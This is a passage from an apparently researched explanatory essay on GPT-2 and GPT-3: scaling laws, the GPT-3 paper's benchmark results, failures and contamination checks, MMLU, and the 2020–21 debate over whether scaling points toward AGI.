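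| Summarising news | Article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| French to English | Pairs of translated sentences, then a new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |

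F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a human answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

GPT-2's most respectable result was in reading, where it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. However, a fine-tuned system based on BERT was already close to human level. The researchers examined GPT-2's answers and found that it often used crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

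The summaries were barely better than random sentences. But when the researchers removed "TL;DR:", the internet abbreviation that often precedes a summary, the score fell by 6.4 points. This drop matters more for the claim about method than the score itself, because it means a few characters of text had changed which task the model performed. GPT-2 still did the task badly, and Radford and colleagues openly described its performance without fine-tuning as "far from use-able".

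GPT-2's prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, so what Brown and colleagues later called few-shot testing was not entirely new with GPT-3. They added a systematic exploration of the different settings.

There were already signs that size would help. Radford and colleagues had trained four models. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, got less than 1 per cent of the factual questions right, and GPT-2, the largest, answered 5.3 times as many correctly. Overlap between the test material and the training text explained little of GPT-2's performance, adding about 0.5 to 1 point on the reading test. All four models could have learned more from the training text, and their error was still falling when training stopped.

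### The scaling law for model size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned these signs into a formula. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and several, including Kaplan, later worked on GPT-3. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss on text that the models had not seen. For models that had enough data and trained until they nearly stopped improving, one curve fitted the results:

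$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

$L$ is the loss per token, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The exponent $\alpha_N$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the model grows. The constant $N_c$ fixes the scale of the curve, but its value depends on how the tokenizer divides text and has no deeper meaning.

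With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5 per cent ($2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$). The network's shape mattered much less than its size, since a wide, shallow model did nearly as well as a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters.

GPT-3 was about 117 times as large as GPT-2. Putting both sizes into the formula gives

$$L(1.5 \times 10^{9}) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 2.30$$

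$$L(1.75 \times 10^{11}) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{1.75 \times 10^{11}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 1.60$$

The formula predicts a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size, a fall of about 30 per cent. This means that the probability given to the correct next token, taken as a geometric average, roughly doubles from about one in ten to about one in five. The predicted loss falls smoothly as models grow, with no sudden drop at any size.

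In January 2020 this was an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study was only as big as GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend could not continue forever, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take about a factor of ten. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fall within that range, so training it was a real test of the law. Brown and colleagues later reported only small deviations from the related trend for computing power.

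The paper also advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, connects this advice with the development of large models such as GPT-3, which is some evidence that the scaling law influenced GPT-3. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in their paper on the model Chinchilla. They recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the computing power should use about three times as much of each. By that standard GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

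### Why the loss does not tell you what a model can do

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular task, so a 30 per cent fall in loss does not imply a 30 per cent gain in ability.

A language model could become fairly good at arithmetic without any visible change in its loss curve. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 per cent is useless at arithmetic and has a loss of about 5 on those tokens. A model that gives it 90 per cent is fairly good and has a loss of about 0.1. If the two models are equal at everything else, their average losses differ by only 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training the same model again from a different random start changes the loss by about 0.02, forty times as much.

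The loss could also fall without any useful ability appearing, if a larger model only got better at predicting the quirks of its training text. Brown and colleagues raise this worry, which is a reason to test models on tasks directly.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on language tasks, and that smooth improvement might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this with economic growth, where you can't tell from a smooth total which technologies produced it. From 2022 on, researchers disputed whether abilities do appear suddenly. In early 2020, the scaling law supported the prediction that GPT-3 would be better at predicting text. Brown and colleagues further hypothesized that it would also be better at learning from a prompt, which they described as plausible and set out to test.

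### The case against more scaling

Some researchers thought building larger models was the wrong approach. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that the returns from scale were diminishing and that a model could not learn what language means from text alone.

Their evidence of diminishing returns came from LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that people need the earlier sentences to guess the word. GPT-2, the 8-billion-parameter Megatron-LM and the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG scored within a few points of one another, and none exceeded 68 per cent. The last doubling in size had raised the score by 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues quote the conclusion that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward".

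I don't think LAMBADA supports this conclusion very well. The gain from 66.5 to 68 per cent cuts the errors by 4.5 per cent, which is about what the scaling law predicts for the loss after one doubling. Error rate and loss are different quantities, so the match may be partly luck, but the result doesn't suggest that scaling had stopped working. The test was also flawed. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable continuations that didn't end the sentence, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the next word had to be the last. When Radford and colleagues filtered out common words that rarely end a sentence, GPT-2's score rose from 53 to 63 per cent with no change to the model, a much bigger gain than the 1.5 points from the doubling.

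Kaplan and colleagues agreed that returns diminish, as a power law implies. The disagreement was about whether the remaining gains would be worth their rising cost, which the loss curve could not settle. GPT-3 then gained 8 points on LAMBADA without any examples in the prompt, a result later models have long since surpassed. In a revision of their paper after GPT-3, Bisk and colleagues called the gain impressive but pointed out that it took ten times as many parameters and still left about a quarter of the test unsolved.

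Bisk and colleagues also argued that people learn words while seeing, handling and talking about things, and that much of what they learn this way is too obvious for anyone to write down. They asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on text might learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but they doubted that it would learn how each one feels or how far it gives when squeezed. They proposed adding images, physical action and social interaction, in that order, rather than more text. They could be right about this even if a model scored perfectly on LAMBADA, because the test only covers what a reader can work out from the page.

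## What the GPT-3 paper tested and found, May 2020

Bisk and colleagues doubted that further large increases in model size were the way forward, based on models no larger than Turing-NLG. In May 2020 Brown and colleagues reported on GPT-3, which was ten times as large as Turing-NLG. They tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks of their own, mainly to find out whether a larger model makes better use of the examples in its prompt.

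### Eight models, one body of text

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged, except that in every second layer each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, which saves computation. The models read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-2.

Each model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of texts. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2.

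Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is poor, so the researchers trained a small program to distinguish its pages from better sources, such as Wikipedia and the web pages used to train GPT-2, and kept mostly those that resembled the better sources. Filtering reduced the text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They added English Wikipedia, two collections of books and a larger version of GPT-2's web pages, and drew more often on the sources they trusted most. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93 per cent of the words were English.

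The amount of computation follows from the size of the model and the length of the text. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is therefore about

$$C = 6ND = 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

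A machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need ten years to train GPT-3, compared with tens of days for GPT-2. Training was so expensive that Brown and colleagues could not afford to repeat it when they found a mistake in how they had prepared the training text.

### What goes into the model and what comes out

The researchers never changed GPT-3's parameters for a test. In one task, GPT-3 receives a word with a random symbol or space between all its letters, and has to write the plain word. Here is a prompt in the format that Brown and colleagues used, with invented items and only three solved examples, where the real few-shot test had 100:

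```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
g.a r!d/e n = garden
p!i c.t/u r e = picture
w i.n/t!e r = winter
m/o u!n.t a/i n =
```

GPT-3 receives only this text and continues it one token at a time. If it has picked up the pattern, the most likely continuation is "mountain". The answer counts only if it exactly matches the right word. GPT-3 retains nothing afterwards, so the next question needs its own set of examples.

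Without the solved lines, this would be a zero-shot prompt.

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers put each possible answer after the question in turn and compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave them, usually averaged over the tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. GPT-3 could not produce anything outside the listed answers, so a user who simply typed in the question might have had worse results.

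The researchers drew the examples at random from labelled data for the task. If a test had a separate set of labelled questions for trial runs, they tried several numbers of examples on that set and kept the number that scored best. The few-shot scores therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the prompt contains, though on many datasets still far less than fine-tuning uses.

### Results against earlier systems

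These scores are from 2020, and current systems do far better on tasks of these kinds. They are percentages, except for translation.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 for a fine-tuned system that looks up documents |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 for the previous best |
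| SuperGLUE: eight language tasks | – | – | 71.8 | 69.0 for fine-tuned BERT-Large, 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 for the average applicant, 20 for guessing |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | New test |
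| WiC: same word, same meaning? | – | – | 49.4 | 50 for guessing |
| ANLI, third round: does one text follow from another? | – | – | 40.2 | 33 for guessing, 48.3 for the best fine-tuned system |
| Reversed words | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | New test |

GPT-3 answered the TriviaQA questions without looking anything up, and beat the 50.1 per cent that T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, had reached after fine-tuning on such questions. It did less well on Natural Questions. With examples in the prompt it scored 29.9 per cent, above GPT-2's 4.1 per cent but below the 36.6 per cent of a fine-tuned version of T5. Both tests mainly measure how many facts a model has stored, so the results are evidence of broad knowledge rather than of an ability to learn.

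GPT-2 had often made mistakes on LAMBADA because nothing in its prompt showed that the next word had to end the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, and GPT-3 could infer from several solved exercises that exactly one word was missing. With only one solved exercise, it scored lower than with none, perhaps because one example is too few to show the pattern.

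SuperGLUE provides the most direct comparison with fine-tuning. BERT-Large was trained on 125,000 labelled examples from these tasks, while GPT-3 was given 32 per task in its prompt and needed fewer than eight to outperform BERT-Large. This is good evidence for the claim about method, since one fixed model with a few examples did about as well as a fine-tuned model from two years earlier. But GPT-3 was about 500 times as large as BERT-Large, and the best fine-tuned system still scored 17 points higher than GPT-3. A company that needed only one of these tasks and had labelled data for it would have got better results from fine-tuning.

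GPT-3 got all two-digit additions and 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions right in the few-shot test. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of them right. On three-digit problems, GPT-3 got 80.2 per cent of additions and 94.2 per cent of subtractions right, while every smaller model stayed below 10 per cent. Researchers later disputed whether this was a real jump in ability.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums. They searched the training text for their three-digit problems in two written forms and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and only 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a typical calculation error. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but its results make plain memorisation unlikely.

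Another experiment tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories, and it wrote an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 people in the United States judged the articles and were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 86 per cent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model. GPT-3's prompt also included three complete news articles, because without them it often treated the title as a tweet and wrote replies to it. The prose was convincing, but GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the titles and subtitles, so it made up the details.

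The researchers also defined invented words and asked GPT-3 to use them in sentences. They told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The researchers reported all five of its attempts, and each was at least plausible. Five sentences are too few for a score, but these definitions could not have been in the training text.

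### Failures

In the WiC test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, one sentence might describe an outfitter who provides everything for a safari, and the other an outfitter who sells walking boots. GPT-3 did no better than chance, although the researchers tried several ways of phrasing the question.

In ANLI, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. The first GPT had done this task after fine-tuning. The questions come in three rounds, each designed to be hard for existing models. GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent, where guessing gives 33. Brown and colleagues estimate a random error of about 1.2 points in the third round, so GPT-3 was clearly above chance there. All the smaller models scored at chance.

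The GPT-3 researchers suspected, but did not test, that the model was bad at comparing two pieces of text because it reads only from left to right. It processes the first text before it reaches the second, so it can't use the second to interpret the first. BERT uses the words on both sides of each word. If the researchers are right, the failures come from the model's design, and adding parameters might not be the best fix.

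GPT-3's arithmetic got rapidly worse as the numbers grew. It got about a quarter of four-digit sums right, but only 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit sums. It also got 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3 per cent of short expressions such as 9 × (7 + 5). A child who has learned to add by columns can add numbers of any length, with some slips, so GPT-3 had at best an unreliable version of the method. However, it had to answer without written working, and many adults could not do five-digit sums that way either.

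None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3's tokens are mostly whole words or large pieces of them, so it has to work out which letters they contain, whereas a person can see the letters. This does not fully explain the failure, because anagrams pose the same difficulty and GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of the easier ones and 15 per cent of the harder ones.

GPT-3 also contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. Brown and colleagues noticed informally that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Yet it beat the previous best system on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee sensible answers to similar questions outside the test.

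### Larger models gained more from examples

Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy without examples rose steadily with size, and accuracy with examples rose faster. This is the main finding of the paper. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples surprising, and described it as mostly absent in GPT-2. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure, and individual tests varied a good deal. The figures here are percentages correct, first without examples and then with several:

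| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions: factual questions | 1.8 → 5.5 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| Winogrande: what a pronoun refers to | 52.0 → 51.3 | 67.9 → 70.0 | 70.2 → 77.7 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| HellaSwag: how a story continues | 33.7 → 33.5 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |

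On Winogrande, the smallest model gained nothing from the examples and the largest gained 7.5 points. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format halved the smallest model's score but raised GPT-3's by 10 points. TriviaQA partly breaks the pattern, because the 13-billion-parameter model gained more than twice as much from examples as GPT-3, though it also had more room to improve. On HellaSwag, examples made almost no difference at any model size.

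Larger models may gain more from examples because they are better learners, or because they are better at working out what kind of answer the questioner wants. The second explanation fits WebQuestions well. Examples can show that the answer should be a short name or a date, but they do not contain the answer to the next question, so most of GPT-3's 27-point gain must come from knowledge it already had. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of their answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3.

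The symbol-removal task is better evidence of learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do it from the instruction alone and text in this form is unlikely to be common on the web. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a useful system, since a few examples improved the answers in both cases.

### Had GPT-3 seen the test questions?

Before training, Brown and colleagues searched their training text for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and cut out each match together with the 200 characters around it. They later found that a bug had made this filter fail on long documents such as books. They could not afford to retrain the model, so they tried to measure how much the remaining overlap had affected its test scores.

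For each test, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports GPT-3's score without the questions that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training text. If GPT-3 had memorised answers, this second score should have been lower. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions had a match, yet most scores barely changed. On LAMBADA, 43 per cent of the passages had a match, and GPT-3 scored 86.0 per cent without them, compared with 86.4 per cent on the full test.

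Many matches were harmless. In three reading tests, over 90 per cent of the questions had a match, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training text contained only the passage and not the questions with their answers. The researchers marked two other results as doubtful with an asterisk. The training text contained 132 of the 273 pronoun puzzles in a test called Winograd, though in a different format, and GPT-3 did slightly worse on the puzzles without a match. On PIQA, it scored 3 points lower on the questions without a match. A much smaller model, with less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the matching questions were easier. They left out several other tests because the training text contained nearly all of them.

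This check could miss memorisation if the clean questions happened to be easier than the rest. Brown and colleagues consider that unlikely, because the difference in difficulty would have to cancel the effect of memorisation almost exactly on many tests at once. The check also misses paraphrases, because it searches for identical words. That hardly matters for TriviaQA, which tests facts that a model has read somewhere, but it matters more for the claim that a task was new to GPT-3, since a task can appear in text in more forms than anyone can search for.

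### The limits that the researchers saw

Brown and colleagues could not determine whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining. They describe a range from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from nothing, and think GPT-3's place in that range varies by task. It must have learned to translate during pretraining, because a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach French. The tasks most likely to involve learning something new are using invented words and unscrambling letters. They add that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

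They also expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually reach a limit, and thought GPT-3 might already be close to it. Training gives every token the same weight, so a model gets no more credit for predicting the crucial name in a sentence than for predicting an "of". A useful assistant should pursue goals, which is different from predicting text. GPT-3 also had no experience of the physical world. They cited Bisk and colleagues on this last point despite disagreeing with them about LAMBADA, so the two groups were closer than their dispute over scaling suggests. As remedies, they proposed learning from human judgements what to aim for, fine-tuning by trial and error with rewards, and adding images. They concluded that models of this size may be "an important ingredient" in building general language systems that can adapt to new tasks.

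### An exam in 57 subjects

The first broad test of GPT-3 by outside researchers came in September 2020, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The test, usually called MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Many came from practice material for real exams. The researchers gave GPT-3 up to five solved questions from a subject, followed by a new one with four options, and took as its answer the letter from A to D to which it gave the highest probability.

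GPT-3 averaged 43.9 per cent when given examples and 37.7 per cent without them. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8 per cent, based on the top 5 per cent of candidates in the real exams and on educated guesses where those results were missing. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* reported that a newer model, Gopher, scored 60 per cent, a level forecasters had expected between June 2022 and June 2023. Later models have scored much higher.

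GPT-3's scores varied widely, from 69 per cent on US foreign policy to 26 per cent on college chemistry, and it did not reach expert level in any subject. Oddly, it scored higher on college medicine (47.4 per cent) than on elementary mathematics (29.9 per cent). When Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the abbreviation for the order of operations, GPT-3 expanded it correctly but then gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it answered 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5 per cent confidence.

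Three smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9 and 26.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. They probably contained some knowledge of these subjects but could not handle the format from a prompt, since GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 32.4 per cent after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Size helped a great deal on this test, but UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters that had been trained on other sets of questions and answers, scored 48.9 per cent, beating GPT-3 at a sixteenth of its size.

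### GPT-3 under the older definitions

GPT-3 would have scored close to zero on Nilsson's employment test, which counts the paid jobs that a machine could do acceptably, because nothing in either paper amounts to a whole job. News writing came closest. GPT-3 could write a convincing 200 words under a headline it was given, but a reporter also has to find out what happened. It could correct English grammar, but one correction changed the meaning of a sentence about renting a house by dropping the word "cheap", so an editor would still have had to read every line.

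The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", but GPT-3 only continued the text it was given. A system also has to be reliable to work without supervision. Brown and colleagues give the example of a disinformation program that still needs a person to filter its output even if 99 per cent of it is fine. GPT-3 was far less reliable than that at most tasks. It beat untrained online workers on MMLU and the average college applicant on analogies, but it fell short of experts in all 57 MMLU subjects, so it would probably have failed a comparison with people who do the work for a living.

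Nobody calculated GPT-3's universal intelligence, and these tests are not quite environments in Legg and Hutter's sense, because GPT-3 received no reward after an answer. Legg and Hutter's weighting still gives an idea of which results would matter. A very short program can reverse a word or add two numbers. A program that marks answers to trivia questions has to contain all the correct answers, so it is much longer and gets much less weight. GPT-3's failures at reversed words and five-digit sums would therefore affect its score far more than its success on TriviaQA.

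The limit on prompt length would also hold GPT-3 back. If one round of the coin-guessing game takes 10 tokens, GPT-3 can consider only about the last 200 rounds. But it could at least attempt a huge variety of games, so it would probably still rank above a program that can only play chess.

Chollet's definition is the hardest to apply. Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 on his ARC puzzles. The 51.5 per cent they report on "ARC" is for the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions with the same abbreviation. GPT-3's skill can still be compared with its experience, but the result depends on which experience one counts. If only the prompt counts, GPT-3 went from 8 to 67 per cent at removing symbols when given 100 examples, which is respectable, though most people would need one example or none. If pretraining counts as well, the experience includes 300 billion tokens, or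 about 210 billion words at 0.7 words per token. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 4,800 years to read that much.

Chollet would count the training text relevant to a task as experience. GPT-3's training text included a lot that was relevant to trivia and translation, but for removing symbols from words it mostly provided knowledge of spelling, and the model had to get the pattern from the prompt. In 2019 Chollet had placed deep learning at the level of local generalisation, meaning generalisation within one known task. A single model that picks up an unfamiliar letter puzzle without further training seems to go somewhat beyond that. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of a few invented words and five letter puzzles, and GPT-3 solved more than half of the cases in only one of those puzzles.

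## How researchers judged GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021

Brown and colleagues said little about AGI. Other people argued over whether GPT-3 was a step toward it, mostly in blog posts, magazine articles and comment threads. They largely agreed about what OpenAI had built. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers of New York University and the blogger nostalgebraist both described GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2, but they disagreed about how much it mattered that making GPT-2 larger had worked. Chalmers called GPT-3 one of the most important AI systems ever produced, in a July 2020 essay for Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. Nostalgebraist (2020) found Brown and colleagues' paper disappointing.

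### The argument from scale

The fullest case for a turning point came from Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and its error fell about as much as the scaling laws predicted, so the returns to size had not run out.
2. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.
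3. Companies could easily afford much larger models.
4. Larger models will therefore probably gain more abilities that nobody designs, and this may be enough to reach AGI.

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that intelligence needs only simple neural networks and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

The first premise surprised even Branwen. The models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made him think the gains were tailing off, and he had expected further growth to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its performance still followed the trend.

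He did overstate the improvement. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it. But the first figure is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall was

$$\frac{2.30 - 1.73}{2.30} \approx 25\%$$

The same formula gives a loss of about 1.24 for a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power, 28 per cent lower than GPT-3's. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's case, because it makes the next step look about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

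Branwen estimated that OpenAI had spent about 5 million dollars on training GPT-3, and that a model with trillions of parameters would cost 10 to 100 million. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020) argued that Google, Amazon or Microsoft could plausibly spend a billion dollars on a model 100 times as large as GPT-3, since each was already spending about 20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment.

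Branwen also suggested why a larger model might do more than memorise more text. Early in training, memorising is easier, since a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the web contains far too many sums to store. With enough text, a network that can add will predict more of them than one that has only memorised sums, so training will favour the general method. He thought that the ability to learn from a prompt arose in the same way. The training text contains many tasks that differ slightly from page to page, and a network can predict them better with a general ability to pick up patterns than with a separate trick for each one.

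This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it. GPT-3's accuracy also fell rapidly on longer sums, which suggests that it had not learned a fully general method of addition.

The step from the premises to AGI is the doubtful one. The scaling laws could predict a larger model's loss, but Branwen wrote that he knew of nobody who could say what it would learn, or who had predicted with numbers that these abilities would appear where they did.

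### Flat curves and better prompts

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist argued in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the important discovery had come with GPT-2, which showed that a large enough text predictor becomes surprisingly good at many things. Few people knew this at the time, but everyone in the field knew it by 2020, so he did not consider showing it again with a larger model a fundamental advance. A commenter replied that the GPT-2 paper had only predicted that larger models would become more capable and more general, and that GPT-3 had now confirmed the prediction. That seems right, and it means GPT-3 deserves credit for the evidence, though the idea came from GPT-2.

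He also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from its prompts. On SuperGLUE, the set of eight language tasks, one worked example helped but more added little, whereas a system that learns as it goes should keep improving. The arithmetic prompts puzzled him more because they contained 50 solved sums. Anyone who can add needs at most a hint that the plus sign has its usual meaning, so he couldn't see what the later examples taught. As a better test, he proposed inventing new kinds of arithmetic, with different meanings for the symbols, and seeing whether GPT-3 could learn them from examples about as well as ordinary arithmetic.

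Then there was the question of what a still larger model would do. In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist sorted the tasks by how their scores had changed with model size:

| Scores as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Levelling off below fine-tuned systems | Word meanings (WiC), ANLI, most of the reading tests |
| Too noisy to read | Three of the SuperGLUE tasks |
| Still rising | Winogrande, many translation tests, filling in missing words |

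nostalgebraist expected fine-tuning to stay ahead on the tasks in the first row. A commenter called dxu objected that a curve can stay flat for a while and then rise sharply, as in the third round of ANLI, where every model up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance but GPT-3 scored above it. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise. Neither could prove the other wrong with results from only eight models.

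WiC was a better test of the disagreement, and GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on it. Another commenter reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap by rewriting the prompt, without fine-tuning. If so, the flat curve was partly due to a bad prompt, and the other flat curves might be too. A low score on a prompted test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But an ability that appears only after someone searches for the right wording is not much use to a person who doesn't already know the answer.

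nostalgebraist later took back some of his criticism. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, since a few days spent preparing labelled examples would give better results, and he was taken by surprise when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 for exactly that purpose. He also conceded that it was worth knowing what happens across such a large increase in size, even if the answer is nothing especially new. He kept his main complaint, that the few-shot results were numerically unimpressive and hard to interpret. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a later post, he argued that researchers therefore did not understand GPT-3's capabilities well and should study them in more natural settings than benchmarks. He was not dismissing language models. He thought that GPT-2 had already shown an impressive command of language, and that the benchmarks were a poor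 way to see it.

### Hints of general intelligence

Chalmers was more interested in GPT-3's breadth than in its benchmark scores. He argued that its training is mindless because it only analyses the statistics of text. But predicting text very well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence, and GPT-3 showed glimmers of them. So researchers might reach AGI without working out how a mind works.

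One of Chalmers's examples was a type of letter puzzle. If abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to? A good answer is iijjll, which treats each pair of letters as a unit. Melanie Mitchell, who had been a graduate student with him, had spent years writing Copycat, a program that could solve such puzzles. When she tried them on GPT-3, it did reasonably well, though not as well as Copycat. Chalmers found this remarkable in a system that nobody had prepared for the task. However, these puzzles had been in print for decades, so GPT-3's training text may have included some of them with their answers.

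Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, tried to avoid this problem in her essay for Zimmermann and colleagues by inventing a language, Roish, that could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 worked out the rule from her prompt. Even so, she doubted that there was a clear difference between a model generalising to a new task and combining things from its training data. She compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and GPT-3 to a student who wanders into one exam room after another, looks at the sample questions and does fairly well on most of the exams. She wrote that GPT-3 was still far from human level on most tasks.

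OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to lower expectations. In July 2020 he wrote on Twitter that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much". He said it had serious weaknesses, sometimes made very silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what was coming. This is compatible with Chalmers's view, since Chalmers was writing about where the technology might lead and thought human-level AGI was probably still decades away.

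The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, a technologist at IBM Italy, tested GPT-3 on mathematics, meaning and ethics, and judged that it had failed all three tests. They called any interpretation of it as the beginning of general AI "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a response to their paper, argues that the tests had significant flaws. Even sound tests would only have shown what GPT-3 could not do in 2020, which is weak evidence that it was not the beginning of general AI.

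### Does predicting text require understanding it?

Branwen and Chalmers both relied on the idea that a model has to know something about the world to predict text well. Branwen gave rough estimates of how much different kinds of knowledge improve prediction. A program with no information about language needs 8 bits to encode each character of ordinary text. Knowledge of which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and knowledge of spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, a model's sentences begin to make sense. People need only about 0.7 bits, so the remaining difference must come from whatever people understand and the model doesn't.

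As with arithmetic, each piece of that understanding barely lowers the average prediction error. Knowing whether to write "he" or "she", instead of guessing, saves one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character in a sentence of 70 characters. The last small improvements in prediction may therefore require the most knowledge. Branwen thought that if a model predicted every text as well as a person could, including dialogues, exam questions and proofs, it would be hard to deny that the model understood them.

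He found this argument logically sound, but it had never convinced him. It concerns an ideal predictor and doesn't show that training a real model would produce anything close to one. A real model might need more text than exists, or keep improving at style and trivia without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were smaller than he had feared.

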